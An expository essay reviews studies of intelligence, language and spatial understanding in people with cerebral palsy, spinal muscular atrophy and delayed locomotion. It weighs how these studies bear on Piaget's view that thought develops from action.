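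Comparing the dyskinetic and spastic forms is one way to separate the effects of injury from those of lack of movement. Earlier research often found lower intelligence in dyskinetic cerebral palsy, but it tended to compare groups whose disabilities were not equally severe. In one large European sample, only 16% of the dyskinetic group could walk without aids, compared with 36% of the spastic group. Laporta-Hoyos and colleagues instead compared 52 people with the dyskinetic form and 20 with the spastic form who were similar in age, prematurity and ability to walk, and who turned out to be similar in hand use. On a 36-item version of Raven's matrices, the median score was 27.5 in the dyskinetic group, 24.5 in the spastic group and 35 in people without cerebral palsy. *Characteristics of children with ataxic cerebral palsy* also found higher odds of intellectual disability in the spastic form,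 2.24 times those in the dyskinetic form after adjustment for movement, hand use, communication, age and sex.

If lack of movement alone had lowered the scores, the two groups should have scored about the same. The most likely reason they didn't is that their injuries differ. The dyskinetic form mainly involves structures deep in the brain, and the spastic form mainly involves white matter. Although people with dyskinetic cerebral palsy move a good deal, this doesn't explain the difference in Piaget's terms, because an arm that jerks by itself is not performing an action, let alone repeating one for its effect. Low scores in cerebral palsy are therefore poor evidence that movement makes a large difference to intelligence, though the comparison doesn't rule out some effect.

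The Barcelona researchers also found that some of the people who could not walk performed at an average level. These individuals matter more to the argument than their group's median of 25 on the matrices. Participants had to understand simple instructions and give a clear "yes" and "no" to enter the study, so we can't estimate from their results how common such people are.

### Understanding language without speaking

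Speech is an action too, and some theories give it a large role in learning language. In the 1950s many psychologists thought that children learned language by babbling, imitating adults and being rewarded for it. On that view, a child who could not babble or imitate adults should learn to understand little language.

In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who understood English normally, although a disorder present from birth had always prevented him from speaking. The boy could follow complicated instructions, even when they were recorded and he had no speaker's face or gestures to guide him. Lenneberg concluded that a child can learn the grammar of a language without producing it.

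Fluent writing is better evidence of language ability than apparent understanding, since a child may seem to understand a sentence by catching two or three key words and guessing the rest. Adrian Fourcin published a case of such writing in 1975. Richard Boydell had severe cerebral palsy from birth and could neither speak nor use his hands. At about thirty he received a typewriter that he could operate with his foot, and he was soon writing fluent, grammatical letters. He could hardly have learned English grammar in the few days since the machine arrived, so he must have learned it over the previous three decades by listening and reading.

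Producing speech is therefore not necessary for learning a language. Neither case shows that a child could learn one without interaction, because people talked to both of them and both could respond, if only with a nod or a change of expression. Lenneberg's boy could also carry out instructions with his hands, so his case is evidence only about speech, not about action in general.

Being unable to speak may still limit how much language people learn. Ballester-Plané and colleagues found that people who communicated less effectively in daily life knew fewer words and understood grammar less well, with correlations of about 0.4 after adjustment for age and motor impairment. The same brain injury might cause both problems, or people might communicate poorly because they understand less. But conversation probably matters too, because children can learn words by asking what they mean, and people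 with cerebral palsy who have trouble speaking seldom ask questions. The questions they get tend to be ones they can answer with "yes" or "no".

### Scores that come out too low

Other tests besides the Wechsler scales also rule out children who can't use their hands. *Manual Abilities and Cognition in Children with Cerebral Palsy* notes that most cognitive tests require reaching, pointing, grasping and manipulating objects, often with speed and precision. A child who knows how to arrange coloured blocks but knocks them over gets the same mark as one who doesn't know how. Even children with moderate disabilities are affected. In a study by Sherwell and colleagues (2014), 43% of the children who needed a hand-held aid to walk could not complete a Wechsler test.

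In *Measuring intellectual ability in cerebral palsy*, Ballester-Plané, Laporta-Hoyos and colleagues gave three tests meant to avoid this problem to 44 people with dyskinetic cerebral palsy affecting both sides of the body. All completed Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test in which the examiner says a word and the person chooses one of four pictures. Seven did not complete the third, a nonverbal Wechsler scale, mainly because one part requires tapping a series of cubes in order. Average IQ was highest on Raven's and lowest on the vocabulary test. At an IQ cut-off of 70, Raven's and the vocabulary test agreed on who was intellectually disabled only a little more often than chance would predict.

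Ballester-Plané and colleagues attribute the low vocabulary scores to special schooling and a lack of varied experience and conversation, and prefer Raven's. But the vocabulary scores are still worth considering, because Raven's covers only pattern puzzles and learning words is also part of general intelligence. It is a reasonable guess that people with normal Raven's scores and poor vocabularies would know more words if others had talked to them more, but the tests can't confirm this.

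When a person cannot point, an examiner can use yes/no scanning. The examiner points to each answer in turn and asks whether it is right, and the person replies with any reliable signal, such as a sound, a nod or a change of expression. In the Barcelona studies, people indicated their answers directly wherever possible, with a finger, a head pointer or a steady gaze, and the examiners used scanning only for the rest. Scanning is slow and tiring, but it requires almost no use of the hands. It also makes lucky guessing easy to rule out, because someone who guessed among six options on all 36 Raven's items would get about six right, and would almost never get 20.

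Eye tracking lets a child answer without going through an examiner. A camera tracks where the child looks on a screen, and a long enough look at a picture counts as choosing it. In *Eye-tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in non-verbal children*, Singh, Raman and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-word Malay vocabulary test to 15 children with severe cerebral palsy who spoke five words or fewer. Each child took the test first in the ordinary way and later by gaze, after practising with computer games.

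Two children who had scored zero on the ordinary version of the word-comprehension test scored 36 and 34 when they answered by gaze. Each word had four pictures to choose from, so guessing would have produced a score of about ten. The boy who scored 36 was six years and nine months old and in the most severe category for both movement and hand use. Children of his age without disabilities score 31.6 on average. He took the gaze test second, and children without disabilities gained two or three points on their second attempt, but that is far too little to explain a rise from zero to 36.

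But eye tracking isn't always more accurate. Five children did worse by gaze, including a girl whose score dropped from 23 to 5, and across the whole group the two methods did not differ significantly. Another five children never took the test because they did not look at the screen steadily enough to calibrate the camera. Cerebral palsy often affects eye control, so some children can't hold their gaze on a picture, just as others can't hold a finger on it. It is sensible to try several methods and give more weight to a child's best result, provided that it is well above chance and nobody helped.

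Some methods do not require the child to understand that she is taking a test. In a habituation experiment, infants see one example of a category after another until they lose interest, and the experimenter then checks whether something from a new category renews their interest. *The Use of Habituation to Investigate Basic Level and Superordinate Level Categorization* describes such an experiment, which excluded no infant with cerebral palsy for being too severely disabled. Infants with cerebral palsy aged 12 to 18 months were less able to form a simple category than infants without disabilities. The task required little use of the hands, so clumsiness is an unlikely explanation for this result, but brain injury is a likely one.

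### Scores that come out too high

The opposite error, a score that is too high, can occur when a helper knows the answer. In yes/no scanning, an examiner may pause a little longer at the correct picture, or sound more hopeful when she asks about it. A child who notices this can get a high score without solving the problems. The helper may also be the only person who can interpret the child's signals, and a mother who is sure that her son knows the answer may read an ambiguous movement as "yes". Even a score far above chance does not rule out this error, because the correct answers could have come from the helper.

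Facilitated communication is the worst example of this error. A facilitator holds or steadies a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Melbourne in the 1970s with Anne McDonald, a teenager with severe cerebral palsy, and it later spread widely among people with autism. People who had never shown any sign that they could read or write began to produce articulate sentences, and sometimes whole books. If the words were their own, these cases would be among the most impressive successes on record.

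Researchers tested this by keeping the answer from the facilitator. In 1993 Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to twelve people with autism and their facilitators. Neither member of a pair could see the other's picture. When the two pictures were different, none of the typed answers correctly named what the disabled person had seen, and some named what the facilitator had seen. Other blinded tests have repeatedly had the same result. Most facilitators seem to have been sincere, and to have guided the hand without realising it.

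Some supporters of facilitated communication reply that being tested makes disabled people anxious or destroys their trust in the facilitator. Anxiety might explain a blank page or a wrong answer, but not why a person would type the name of a picture that only the facilitator could see.

Testimony obtained through facilitated communication therefore cannot count as evidence that a paralysed person became intelligent, however eloquent it is. A failed authorship test shows only that the words came from someone else, not that the person lacks intelligence. Boydell's letters can count as evidence because he worked the typewriter with his own foot. If a child needs a parent to interpret her signals, the parent can still take part in testing, as long as the parent wears headphones and cannot see the page.

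## Intelligence in children with spinal muscular atrophy

Low intelligence scores in people with cerebral palsy are hard to interpret because cerebral palsy also involves brain injury. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) seemed to avoid this problem because doctors long believed that it did not affect the brain. If they were right, a baby with SMA type 1 has a healthy brain but can barely move, which is probably about as close as nature comes to an ideal test of whether intelligence requires sensorimotor interaction.

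The weakness also starts early enough to be relevant to the question. Even babies with severe type 1 usually seem healthy at birth and become less active after about a month, according to *Analysis of SMN protein in umbilical cord blood and postnatal peripheral blood*. Piaget's secondary circular reactions, such as shaking a rattle for the noise, normally start at about four months, so many of these babies are losing strength before they reach that age.

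### The untreated survivors

Doctors often remarked on how bright children with SMA seemed, and early tests supported this impression. In 2002, von Gontard and colleagues compared 96 children and adolescents with SMA, aged 6 to 18, with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, gives the patients' average IQ as 110 on Raven's matrices and 114 on the verbal part of a Wechsler test. The adolescents with SMA did better than the healthy comparison group, perhaps because they had put the effort into learning that other teenagers put into sport.

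Eighteen of the 96 were diagnosed with type 1, and they scored about as well as the rest. But they were probably mild cases. Zappa and colleagues point out that type 1 by definition begins before six months, whereas the families of these 18 noticed the first signs at an average of 6.5 months. The 18 had also lived to at least age six, at a time when most children with type 1 died before they were two. Many had probably spent a couple of months grabbing things before they weakened, so they are not much better as a test than children with type 2.

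Zappa and colleagues looked for more severe cases in the records of a Milan hospital from 2012 to 2017 and found 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, who had never received a drug for the disease. All 22 used ventilators, seven through an opening in the windpipe and fifteen through a mask. An examiner gave them Raven's matrices by yes/no scanning, which took at least 45 minutes.

The 22 children had a median IQ of 120, and none scored below 100. The ten physically weakest, who had types 1a and 1b, did as well as the twelve with type 1c. The correlation between IQ and motor score was 0.02, although a study this small could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.4. The two oldest children had no voice and scored 3 and 4 on the 64-point motor scale, but each had an IQ of 110. Thirteen children also finished a grammar test, in which the child chooses the picture that matches a spoken sentence.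 Their median score was at the 50th percentile.

If these scores are even roughly right, children can learn to reason normally with very little use of their hands. But the records don't show what each child could do in her first two years, and because SMA gets worse with time, a motor score of 3 at the age of ten doesn't prove that a child was equally weak at eight months. Fifteen of the children could also move around in powered wheelchairs, which eight drove with a small joystick and seven with switches. The study is therefore strong evidence that infants don't need to handle objects skilfully to develop normal reasoning, but only weak evidence that they don't need to affect their surroundings at all.

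### Is 120 too good to be true?

Twenty-one of the 22 children scored above the 50th percentile of the Italian norms for Raven's. The chance of at least 21 out of 22 randomly chosen children doing so is about one in 180,000. Unless SMA makes children more intelligent, either the children who took the test were an unusual group or the test overestimated their intelligence.

They were certainly an unusual group. In those years, 74 children with type 1 came to the hospital, and 35 met the conditions of the study. Ten of the 35 had incomplete records, and the parents of three had not signed a consent form. Some children failed to meet the conditions only because they were too young or in a drug trial. But the conditions also excluded children with epilepsy, low blood oxygen or no reliable way to signal "yes" and "no". A child with a severe intellectual disability would have had trouble learning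 to signal these answers, and if she had given up halfway through the test, her record would have been incomplete.

*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy in China who received no treatment until they were four and six, and whose IQs were 40 or below. They took Wechsler tests, which are unfair to paralysed children, but weak hands do not explain why the boy could not recognise familiar objects.

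The examiner may also have given away answers with her finger or voice, and Zappa and colleagues do not describe any precaution against such cueing. However, she gave the grammar test in the same way, and the children's scores on it were only average. If she had been cueing the children, those scores should have been inflated too. Cueing may have added a few points, but it probably doesn't explain most of the result.

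Comparing the children with the norms may also have overestimated their ability. Children normally take Raven's by pointing for themselves, and a four-year-old may pick the first piece that looks right. Scanning makes a child consider the options one by one, which could well raise her score. Zappa and colleagues did not have healthy children take the test by scanning, so we can't tell by how much. The norms also start at age three and a half, and three of the 22 children had only just turned three, but leaving them out does not change the median.

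So 120 is probably too high an estimate of the average for children with type 1 in general. But even if every score were 15 points too high, all 22 children would still be in the normal range, which is enough for the argument from congenital paralysis.

A Brazilian experiment with untreated children had a less encouraging result. In *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, Polido and colleagues asked 12 children with type 1 SMA and 12 healthy children, aged three to nine, to match pairs on a screen using an eye tracker. In the first task the pairs were identical figures, and the two groups got about the same number right. The children then matched figures to colours, capital letters to small ones, and numerals to written numbers. On all three of these tasks, the children with SMA made more mistakes and took longer.

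The eye tracker recorded the answers, so cueing is less of a concern in the Brazilian study than in the Milan one. But two of the three harder tasks depend on knowing letters and numbers, which a child may not know if nobody has taught her. All but one of the Milan children attended school or kindergarten regularly. Missed teaching explains the trouble with colours less well. The children with SMA also had more difficulty as the number of pictures grew, which suggests a problem with attention, and some of them may have been unused to the eye tracker. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a child could do well on Raven's and badly on the Brazilian test. For the same reason, a high Raven's score doesn't prove that a child's other cognitive abilities are fine.

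### Children who received treatment

People with SMA have no working copy of the gene SMN1, which makes most of the body's SMN protein. They depend on a backup gene, SMN2, which makes only a little. People with more copies of SMN2 usually have milder disease. Since 2016, regulators have approved three treatments. Nusinersen and risdiplam make SMN2 produce more useful protein, while onasemnogene abeparvovec uses a virus to deliver a working copy of SMN1. Children with type 1 who would once have died in infancy now often learn to sit, and a few walk. If action drives intelligence, these children should be at least as intelligent as the Milan survivors.

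Several groups have tested children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). *Cognitive function in SMA patients with 2 or 3 SMN2 copies* (Steffens et al., 2024) studied 20 children in Germany who had started treatment in their first year, all but one after symptoms appeared. *Impaired Neurodevelopment in Children with 5q-SMA* (Kölbel et al.) tested 40 German children diagnosed through newborn screening so that treatment could start early. *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* (Ngawa, Dal Farra et al., 2023) followed 18 children in Belgium. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi et al., 2026) studied 32 toddlers with type 1 SMA at a different Milan hospital, all of whom had started treatment after symptoms appeared.

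These studies mostly used the Bayley scales, a set of tasks for children up to three and a half years old. Some tasks in the cognitive part require reaching for or handling objects. In the general population, about 16% of children score below 85.

| Study | Children | Age at testing | Test | Scored below about 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zappa and colleagues** | 22, untreated | 3 to 11 years | Raven's, by scanning | None |
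| **Steffens and colleagues** | 20, nearly all treated after symptoms | 2 to 5 years | Bayley or a preschool Wechsler test | 11 |
| **Kölbel and colleagues** | 40, found by newborn screening | 2 to 3½ years | Bayley | 14 |
| **Ngawa and colleagues** | 11, treated after symptoms | Up to 3½ years | Bayley | 4 |
| **Ngawa and colleagues** | 7, treated before symptoms | Up to 3½ years | Bayley | 1 |
| **Biagi and colleagues** | 32, treated after symptoms | 1½ to 2½ years | Bayley | 14 |

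Steffens and colleagues found that children who had reached more motor milestones also had better cognitive scores. Shapiro reports in *Around half of treated SMA type 1 children show cognitive dysfunction* that all the children who could walk scored in the normal range, and all those who had only learned to hold up their heads scored below it. This fits the idea that action builds intelligence, but the walkers also had milder disease, which could have protected their brains as well as their muscles. Children who started treatment later also did better, probably because their symptoms were less severe. All eight boys had low scores, compared with three of the twelve girls, and the boys were generally sicker.

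In the screened German group, the average cognitive score was 95, close to normal, but the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 instead of the usual 15. Six children scored above average. Ten of the 17 children with two copies of SMN2 scored below average, compared with four of the 23 with more copies. Kölbel and colleagues concluded that the developing brain needs SMN protein early. That may be right, but children with two copies also tend to be weaker, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether their lower scores came from a lack of SMN protein or a lack of sensorimotor practice.

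In the Belgian study, the children who started treatment before they had symptoms had better cognitive scores, which could come from the earlier treatment or from having a milder disease. All seven of them had three or four copies of SMN2, while eight of the eleven who started after symptoms appeared had only two. Ngawa and colleagues found no difference in cognitive scores between children with two copies and all the others, but with 18 children they could have detected only a very large one.

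### Hands and minds

Biagi and colleagues examined hand skills separately from general strength, so their study is the most relevant to Piaget. The toddlers had a median cognitive score of 85 and a median language score of 80. Almost all had the lowest possible score on the Bayley gross motor scale, which covers milestones such as walking. Their scores on the fine motor scale, which covers the hands, ranged from very poor to excellent. Fine motor scores correlated with cognitive scores at 0.65.

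Biagi and colleagues measured gross motor function with the same 64-point scale as Zappa and colleagues, and found no significant correlation with cognitive scores. When they adjusted for gross motor function, the relationship between hand skill and cognition hardly changed. They note that theories of embodied cognition would predict this pattern, since infants explore objects with their hands. They also suggest that fine motor skill and thought may rely on some of the same parts of the brain.

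A simpler possibility is that both scales partly measure how well a child can use their hands. Biagi and colleagues reply that the cognitive items give credit for reaching the goal, however slowly or awkwardly the child does it. That answers the objection for a clumsy child, but not for one who can't lift the toy at all. Cognitive ability could also affect fine motor scores, because a toddler who understands what the tester wants will do better on the test.

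The language scores are another reason to doubt that exploring objects explains the results. They correlated with hand skill at 0.75, at least as strongly as the cognitive scores did, although many language items only require a child to recognise things or follow simple requests. It would be odd if exploring objects helped language at least as much as problem-solving. A general influence on all three scores, such as brain health or tiredness during testing, seems at least as likely.

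The lack of a significant correlation with gross motor function is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For motor function at the time of testing, the p-value was 0.073, which in a group of 32 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The children who scored below 85 also had lower motor scores before treatment than the others, with a median of 23.5 compared with 31.

*Motor and neurocognitive profiles of children with symptomatic spinal muscular atrophy* shows how much scores on these scales can change as a child gets stronger. It followed 12 infants with two copies of SMN2 for a year after gene therapy. Their median score on a learning scale rose from 26 to 68.5 and their hand-eye coordination score rose from 34 to 68, while their gross motor score stayed at the bottom. Much of the rise probably came from the children becoming able to do what the tester asked. A defender of Piaget could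 say that they learned more once they could use their hands, but it is very unlikely that their intelligence more than doubled in a year.

### Older children and adults

Adults with SMA can usually answer aloud, so they are easier to test fairly. Kizina and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, gave 33 adults a Wechsler test without the timed tasks and the block-arranging task. The group averaged about 96 on verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning and working memory. The 15 people with type 2, who had never walked, averaged 96, 91 and 90 on these three parts. The last two scores were significantly below the population average of 100, but not significantly below those of people with type 3, who had learned to walk.

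A nine-point deficit in perceptual reasoning is about what one might expect if early movement helped modestly. But the deficit in working memory was just as large, and it is less clear why crawling would help with remembering a string of digits. Lack of schooling is an unlikely explanation, since 21 of the 32 people with types 2 and 3 had qualified for university, compared with about a third of German school leavers. The only participant with type 1 had a working memory score of 142 and a university degree, but he also had six copies of SMN2, which makes him a very unusual case.

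The studies that Gnazzo and colleagues reviewed consistently found that most people with types 2 and 3 have normal general intelligence. In one study of 57 children, 3% had a mild intellectual disability and 11% were above average. The most common weaknesses were in working memory and processing speed. Gnazzo and colleagues argue that these weaknesses reflect real effects on the brain, because they appear on many different tests. Their argument is more convincing for working memory than for processing speed, since tests of speed usually require quick movements and the children with weaker muscles scored lower.

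The review is less reassuring about type 1. In a study of 31 treated children averaging nearly six years old, including some who had started treatment before symptoms, 51% had normal intelligence, 19% were borderline and 29% had an intellectual disability. The researchers used Raven's and another nonverbal test as well as the Wechsler scales. So testing children too young, or with toys they can't lift, does not fully explain the low scores in treated toddlers.

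### Why do children who move more score lower?

The toddlers in Biagi's study had a median motor score of 51.5, while even the stronger children in the untreated Milan group had a median of only 32. But the toddlers' median cognitive score was 85, compared with 120 for the untreated children. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what the developmental claim predicts.

Selection could produce such a gap even if treatment helped every child. Suppose half of all infants with type 1 have severe disease, which also affects their brains, and would average 75 on an IQ test if they lived, while the other half would average 105. Without treatment, the first half die and researchers find an average of 105. With treatment, everyone survives and the average drops to 90, although no child has become less intelligent.

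This example assumes that the children with the weakest bodies also have the most affected brains. The Milan results don't fit that assumption very well, because the weakest survivors did as well as the others. But ventilators had kept many of the weakest children alive, so survival in that group no longer depended only on how severe the disease was. The requirement that children give a reliable "yes" and "no" may have excluded more children with affected brains than early death did.

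The tests differed as well. When Raven's matrices are given by scanning, a child only has to signal when the right answer is reached, whereas on the Bayley scales a child who can pick things up has an advantage. Age at testing may also matter. Among the Belgian children, cognitive scores seemed to dip between 6 and 12 months and then recover, and the six with suitable data scored higher at their last test than at around nine months. Some of Biagi's toddlers might therefore score much higher at five.

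A shortage of SMN protein in the brain is the most plausible cause of any real impairment. *Therapy development for spinal muscular atrophy* reports that SMN levels in the frontal cortex and in muscle are high before birth and fall soon afterwards. The brain may therefore need the protein most before treatment can start. In *Newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy in Germany*, 47% of the infants with two copies of SMN2 showed signs of disease so early that it had presumably begun in the womb. *Frontotemporal Pathology in Motor Neuron Disease Phenotypes* reports widespread brain shrinkage in type 0 and similar findings in type 1, but no thinning of the cortex in adults with mild forms.

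Treatment may also help the spinal cord more than the brain. Doctors inject nusinersen into the spinal fluid, and Kizina and colleagues cite animal experiments in which very little of it reached brain cells. A child could therefore gain a good deal of movement while her brain remained short of the protein. This would explain why intelligence does not always match movement in treated children. But it would not explain why untreated children, who lacked the protein everywhere, did so well in Milan, unless selection had already removed those whose brains needed it most.

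Brain scans can't easily separate the effects of missing protein from those of missing movement. Stam, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Brain magnetic resonance imaging of patients with spinal muscular atrophy*, scanned 30 untreated people with types 2 and 3. The patients' cortex was thinner than that of healthy people in four of 34 regions, including the temporal pole, which does not control movement. The temporal pole was also thinner than in 17 people with other neuromuscular diseases, which Stam and colleagues took as a sign that SMA itself affects the brain. But most of those 17 had diseases that usually begin in adulthood, so they probably moved normally as children, and a childhood without movement could have caused the difference. The study also did not correct for the number of regions compared, and chance alone would produce one or two differences among 34.

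Breathing trouble could also harm the brain. In Steffens's group, children who needed a ventilator had 12.5 times the risk of a cognitive deficit, though that figure is very imprecise because the group had only 20 children. Ngawa and colleagues suggest that the brain may receive too little blood. Ventilators are unlikely to be the cause, since every child in the untreated Milan group used one and the group's results were good. But the Milan study excluded children with low blood oxygen, so it doesn't show that spells of low oxygen are harmless.

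Life at home may matter as well. Balaji, Kariyawasam and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodevelopmental screening in children with early-onset spinal muscular atrophy*, asked the parents of 37 treated children in Australia to fill in questionnaires about their children's development. Having a parent with no mental health condition was the best predictor of low developmental risk, ahead of having three copies of SMN2. A parent with a mental health condition may have less energy to play and talk with a child, but may also describe the child's development more negatively.

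The untreated children scored higher even though they could do less with their hands than most of the treated ones, so lost manual exploration cannot explain that difference. It might still explain some of the differences among treated children, and Biagi's correlation is the best evidence that it does. Selection and the choice of test probably account for most of the 35-point difference. The impairment that remains at school age looks more like the result of the missing protein, perhaps along with breathing trouble, than of a lack of practice, but nobody has yet studied a group in which these causes can be separated.

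### What would settle it

The effect of the test is the easiest to check. Researchers could give treated children Raven's at age five, by gaze or by scanning with an examiner who cannot see the pictures. They could then compare the results with the same children's Bayley scores at two. If children who scored 85 as toddlers averaged 100 or more, most of the earlier shortfall would have come from the toddler test. Giving healthy children Raven's by scanning too would show whether the method itself raises scores.

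To measure selection, a registry would have to follow every child from diagnosis and count those who died or could not complete a test. It would also help to know how many copies of SMN2 the untreated survivors in Milan had. If nearly all had three or more copies, they would be a poor comparison for treated children with two.

To separate the effects of the missing protein from those of not moving, researchers would need to study children who have only one of the two problems. Some children with two copies of SMN2 start treatment within weeks of birth and go on to move normally. If they still had low scores, lack of movement could not be the reason. Researchers could compare them with infants who are just as weak as untreated children, but because of a muscle disease that doesn't affect the brain. If these infants scored low on a test that needs no hands, despite having breathed well and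 received plenty of attention, missing protein could not be the reason. Doctors would need to record blood oxygen overnight in both groups from the first weeks of life, because a low score at age five can't show whether a child was short of oxygen at three months.

A trial could test the effect of manual exploration directly. Some weak infants would get arm supports that let them reach for toys, while others would get the same toys and equal time with an adult who moves the toys for them. At age five, both groups would take a test that doesn't require using their hands. If the infants with arm supports did clearly better, that would be much better evidence for Piaget's view than a correlation between two sets of Bayley scores.

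## Locomotion and concepts of space

If any concept requires movement, space is the most likely one. Arm supports might let a weak infant play with the toys in front of her, but she still could not crawl behind the sofa. Piaget thought that a baby who stays in one spot can remember where things are relative to her own body, because a toy on her left will stay on her left. Once she can crawl, this stops working, because the same toy is on her right when she reaches the other side of it. She has to learn where it is relative to the room. A child who never crawls may have less reason to learn this.

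Babies who cannot crawl still see a room from different places when people carry them. But Anderson, Campos and colleagues point out in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013) that young babies mostly look at nothing in particular while being carried.

### Crawling and hidden toys

The usual test is Piaget's A-not-B task. An experimenter hides a toy at one of two places, A, and lets an infant find it a few times. She then hides it at B while the infant watches, and makes the infant wait a few seconds before searching. Infants between about 8 and 12 months old often reach for A anyway.

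In 1988, Kermoian and Campos gave this task to infants aged eight and a half months. Some crawled on hands and knees, some used a baby-walker (a seat in a wheeled frame that lets infants push themselves along before they can crawl), and some could not yet get around. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a walker searched at B, compared with 13% of those who could not get around. Infants who used walkers did about as well as crawlers, which makes it less likely that crawlers do better only because they are more mature. But parents decided who got a walker, and parents who buy one may differ in other ways from those who don't.

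Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than infants who could not yet get around, however many weeks they had been crawling. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that infants cannot pay attention to things appearing and disappearing around them. If they are right, moving helps only when infants can pay attention to their surroundings as they move.

Besides spatial understanding, the A-not-B task requires the infant to remember the new hiding place and hold back from a reach that has just worked several times. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* therefore treats it as an early measure of working memory and self-control. In 1992, Bai and Bertenthal used a test that is more clearly about space. They hid a toy under one of two cups and then moved the infant to the other side of the table, so that left and right changed places. On the first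 trial, infants with about seven weeks of hands-and-knees crawling found the toy 72% of the time, compared with 25% for infants who could not yet move around on their own. When the experimenters turned the table instead of moving the infant, crawlers did no better than the others.

Age alone does not easily explain why infants get better at searching for hidden objects after they begin to crawl, because infants who crawl late also seem to improve late. Anderson and colleagues describe infants in Beijing who began to crawl two to four months later than North American infants. They did badly on the A-not-B task at first and improved as they gained crawling experience, whatever age they started. Seven infants with spina bifida, a malformation of the spine that delays movement, found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could get around and on 64% afterwards. A spurt in brain development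 could still bring on both crawling and better searching, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they had not shown a causal effect on searching.

Infants who can crawl also seem to be better at mental rotation, or imagining how an object would look from another angle. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds who could crawl looked longer at the mirror image of an object they had seen before than at the object itself. Those who could not crawl looked equally long at both. In a similar experiment, infants who could walk with support did better than those who could not, even after adjustment for age, but early crawling predicted success only without that adjustment. Results in infants often conflict, but *Spatial thinking in infancy* (Johnson and Moore, 2020) tentatively concludes that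 mental rotation may be possible at three months. If so, crawling might improve the skill but could not be its origin.

### Do early movers stay ahead?

Evidence is mixed on whether infants who crawl or walk early keep an advantage in spatial thinking, as might be expected if such thinking is built on locomotion. Dutch children who walked earlier had better spatial language at 32 months, partly, it seems, because they moved around more when they explored. In another study from the same laboratory, spatial memory at four and six was predicted by how much children had explored, such as by moving around and playing with blocks and nesting cups, but not by the age at which they began moving around. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that late starters catch up, though they also cite a study in which people who had moved around early had better visuospatial memory as adults.

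*Infant walking experience is related to the development of selective attention* (Mulder, Oudgenoeg-Paz and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 913 two-year-olds could find a target among similar-looking distractors. Children who had walked earlier did better, but the link seemed to come entirely from the latest 10% of walkers. For most children, walking a few months earlier seems to make little lasting difference. Even the late walkers' poorer performance may not be due to missed practice, because walking very late can be a sign of a wider developmental problem.

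### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effect of moving from the effect of what an animal sees as it moves. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten could walk, pulling its partner around, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the deep one, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

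In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether the riders had been too timid or clumsy to show what they could see. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, a difference that timidity cannot explain.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens did worse simply because they had paid less attention to their surroundings. They had some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Kittens that paid more attention learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking, while those with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

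The kittens with the go-cart still controlled their own movement, so they are not a serious problem for Held's view. The kittens with the toy cars are a bigger problem, because they learned to see depth by watching other things move. They could still turn their heads and eyes, so they were not completely passive, but the experiment makes it doubtful that an animal has to walk to learn to see depth. It also offers another explanation for the riding eye, since a kitten may pay less attention while something else is moving it.

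### Toddlers who had never crawled

Toddlers with SMA type 2 are in nearly the same position as the carried kitten in the carousel, with the important difference that they can talk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière report three experiments from Rivière's laboratory in France with children who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. Each experiment compared them with healthy children of the same age.

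In one, 12 children with SMA, averaging 30 months old, had to find a small object under one of several cups on a tray after the experimenter had turned the tray through 180 degrees. They did as well as the healthy children, but with 12 children in each group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. The child also stayed still while the tray turned, and in Bai and Bertenthal's study, crawling made no difference to how infants did on that version of the test. A child can solve it by watching the right cup. Carrying the child round to the other side of the table would have been a better test.

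In another experiment, researchers moved the object between three hiding places out of the child's sight, so the child had to work out where it had gone. The 14 children with SMA, who were 29 months old on average, did significantly better than the healthy children. Watching closely would help with this task too, but would not be enough, because the children could not see the object move.

The last experiment tested how well 12 children, averaging 33 months old, understood and produced French words for spatial relations. The children with SMA understood the words as well as the healthy children did, and were better at producing them. Their advantage was clearest for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children, partly because their meaning can depend on where the speaker is. What is behind a tree from one side is in front of it from the other, so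 one might expect children to need to move around objects to learn these words.

All three samples were tiny, and larger ones would be hard to find because only about 20 such children are available for study in France each year. Small samples can easily hide a modest deficit. But these children did better than healthy ones in two of the three experiments, which would be very surprising if never crawling seriously damaged spatial understanding.

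### Watching closely and asking for things

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière discuss two explanations for these results. One is that children with SMA pay closer attention to what they see. Doctors have often remarked that these children observe their surroundings keenly. In the experiment with three hiding places, they were slower than the healthy children to start reaching on the first trial, but not on the second. Weak muscles would have slowed them both times, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the problem. They might also have been hesitant with an unfamiliar task, and a single difference in reaction time is not enough to tell which is right.

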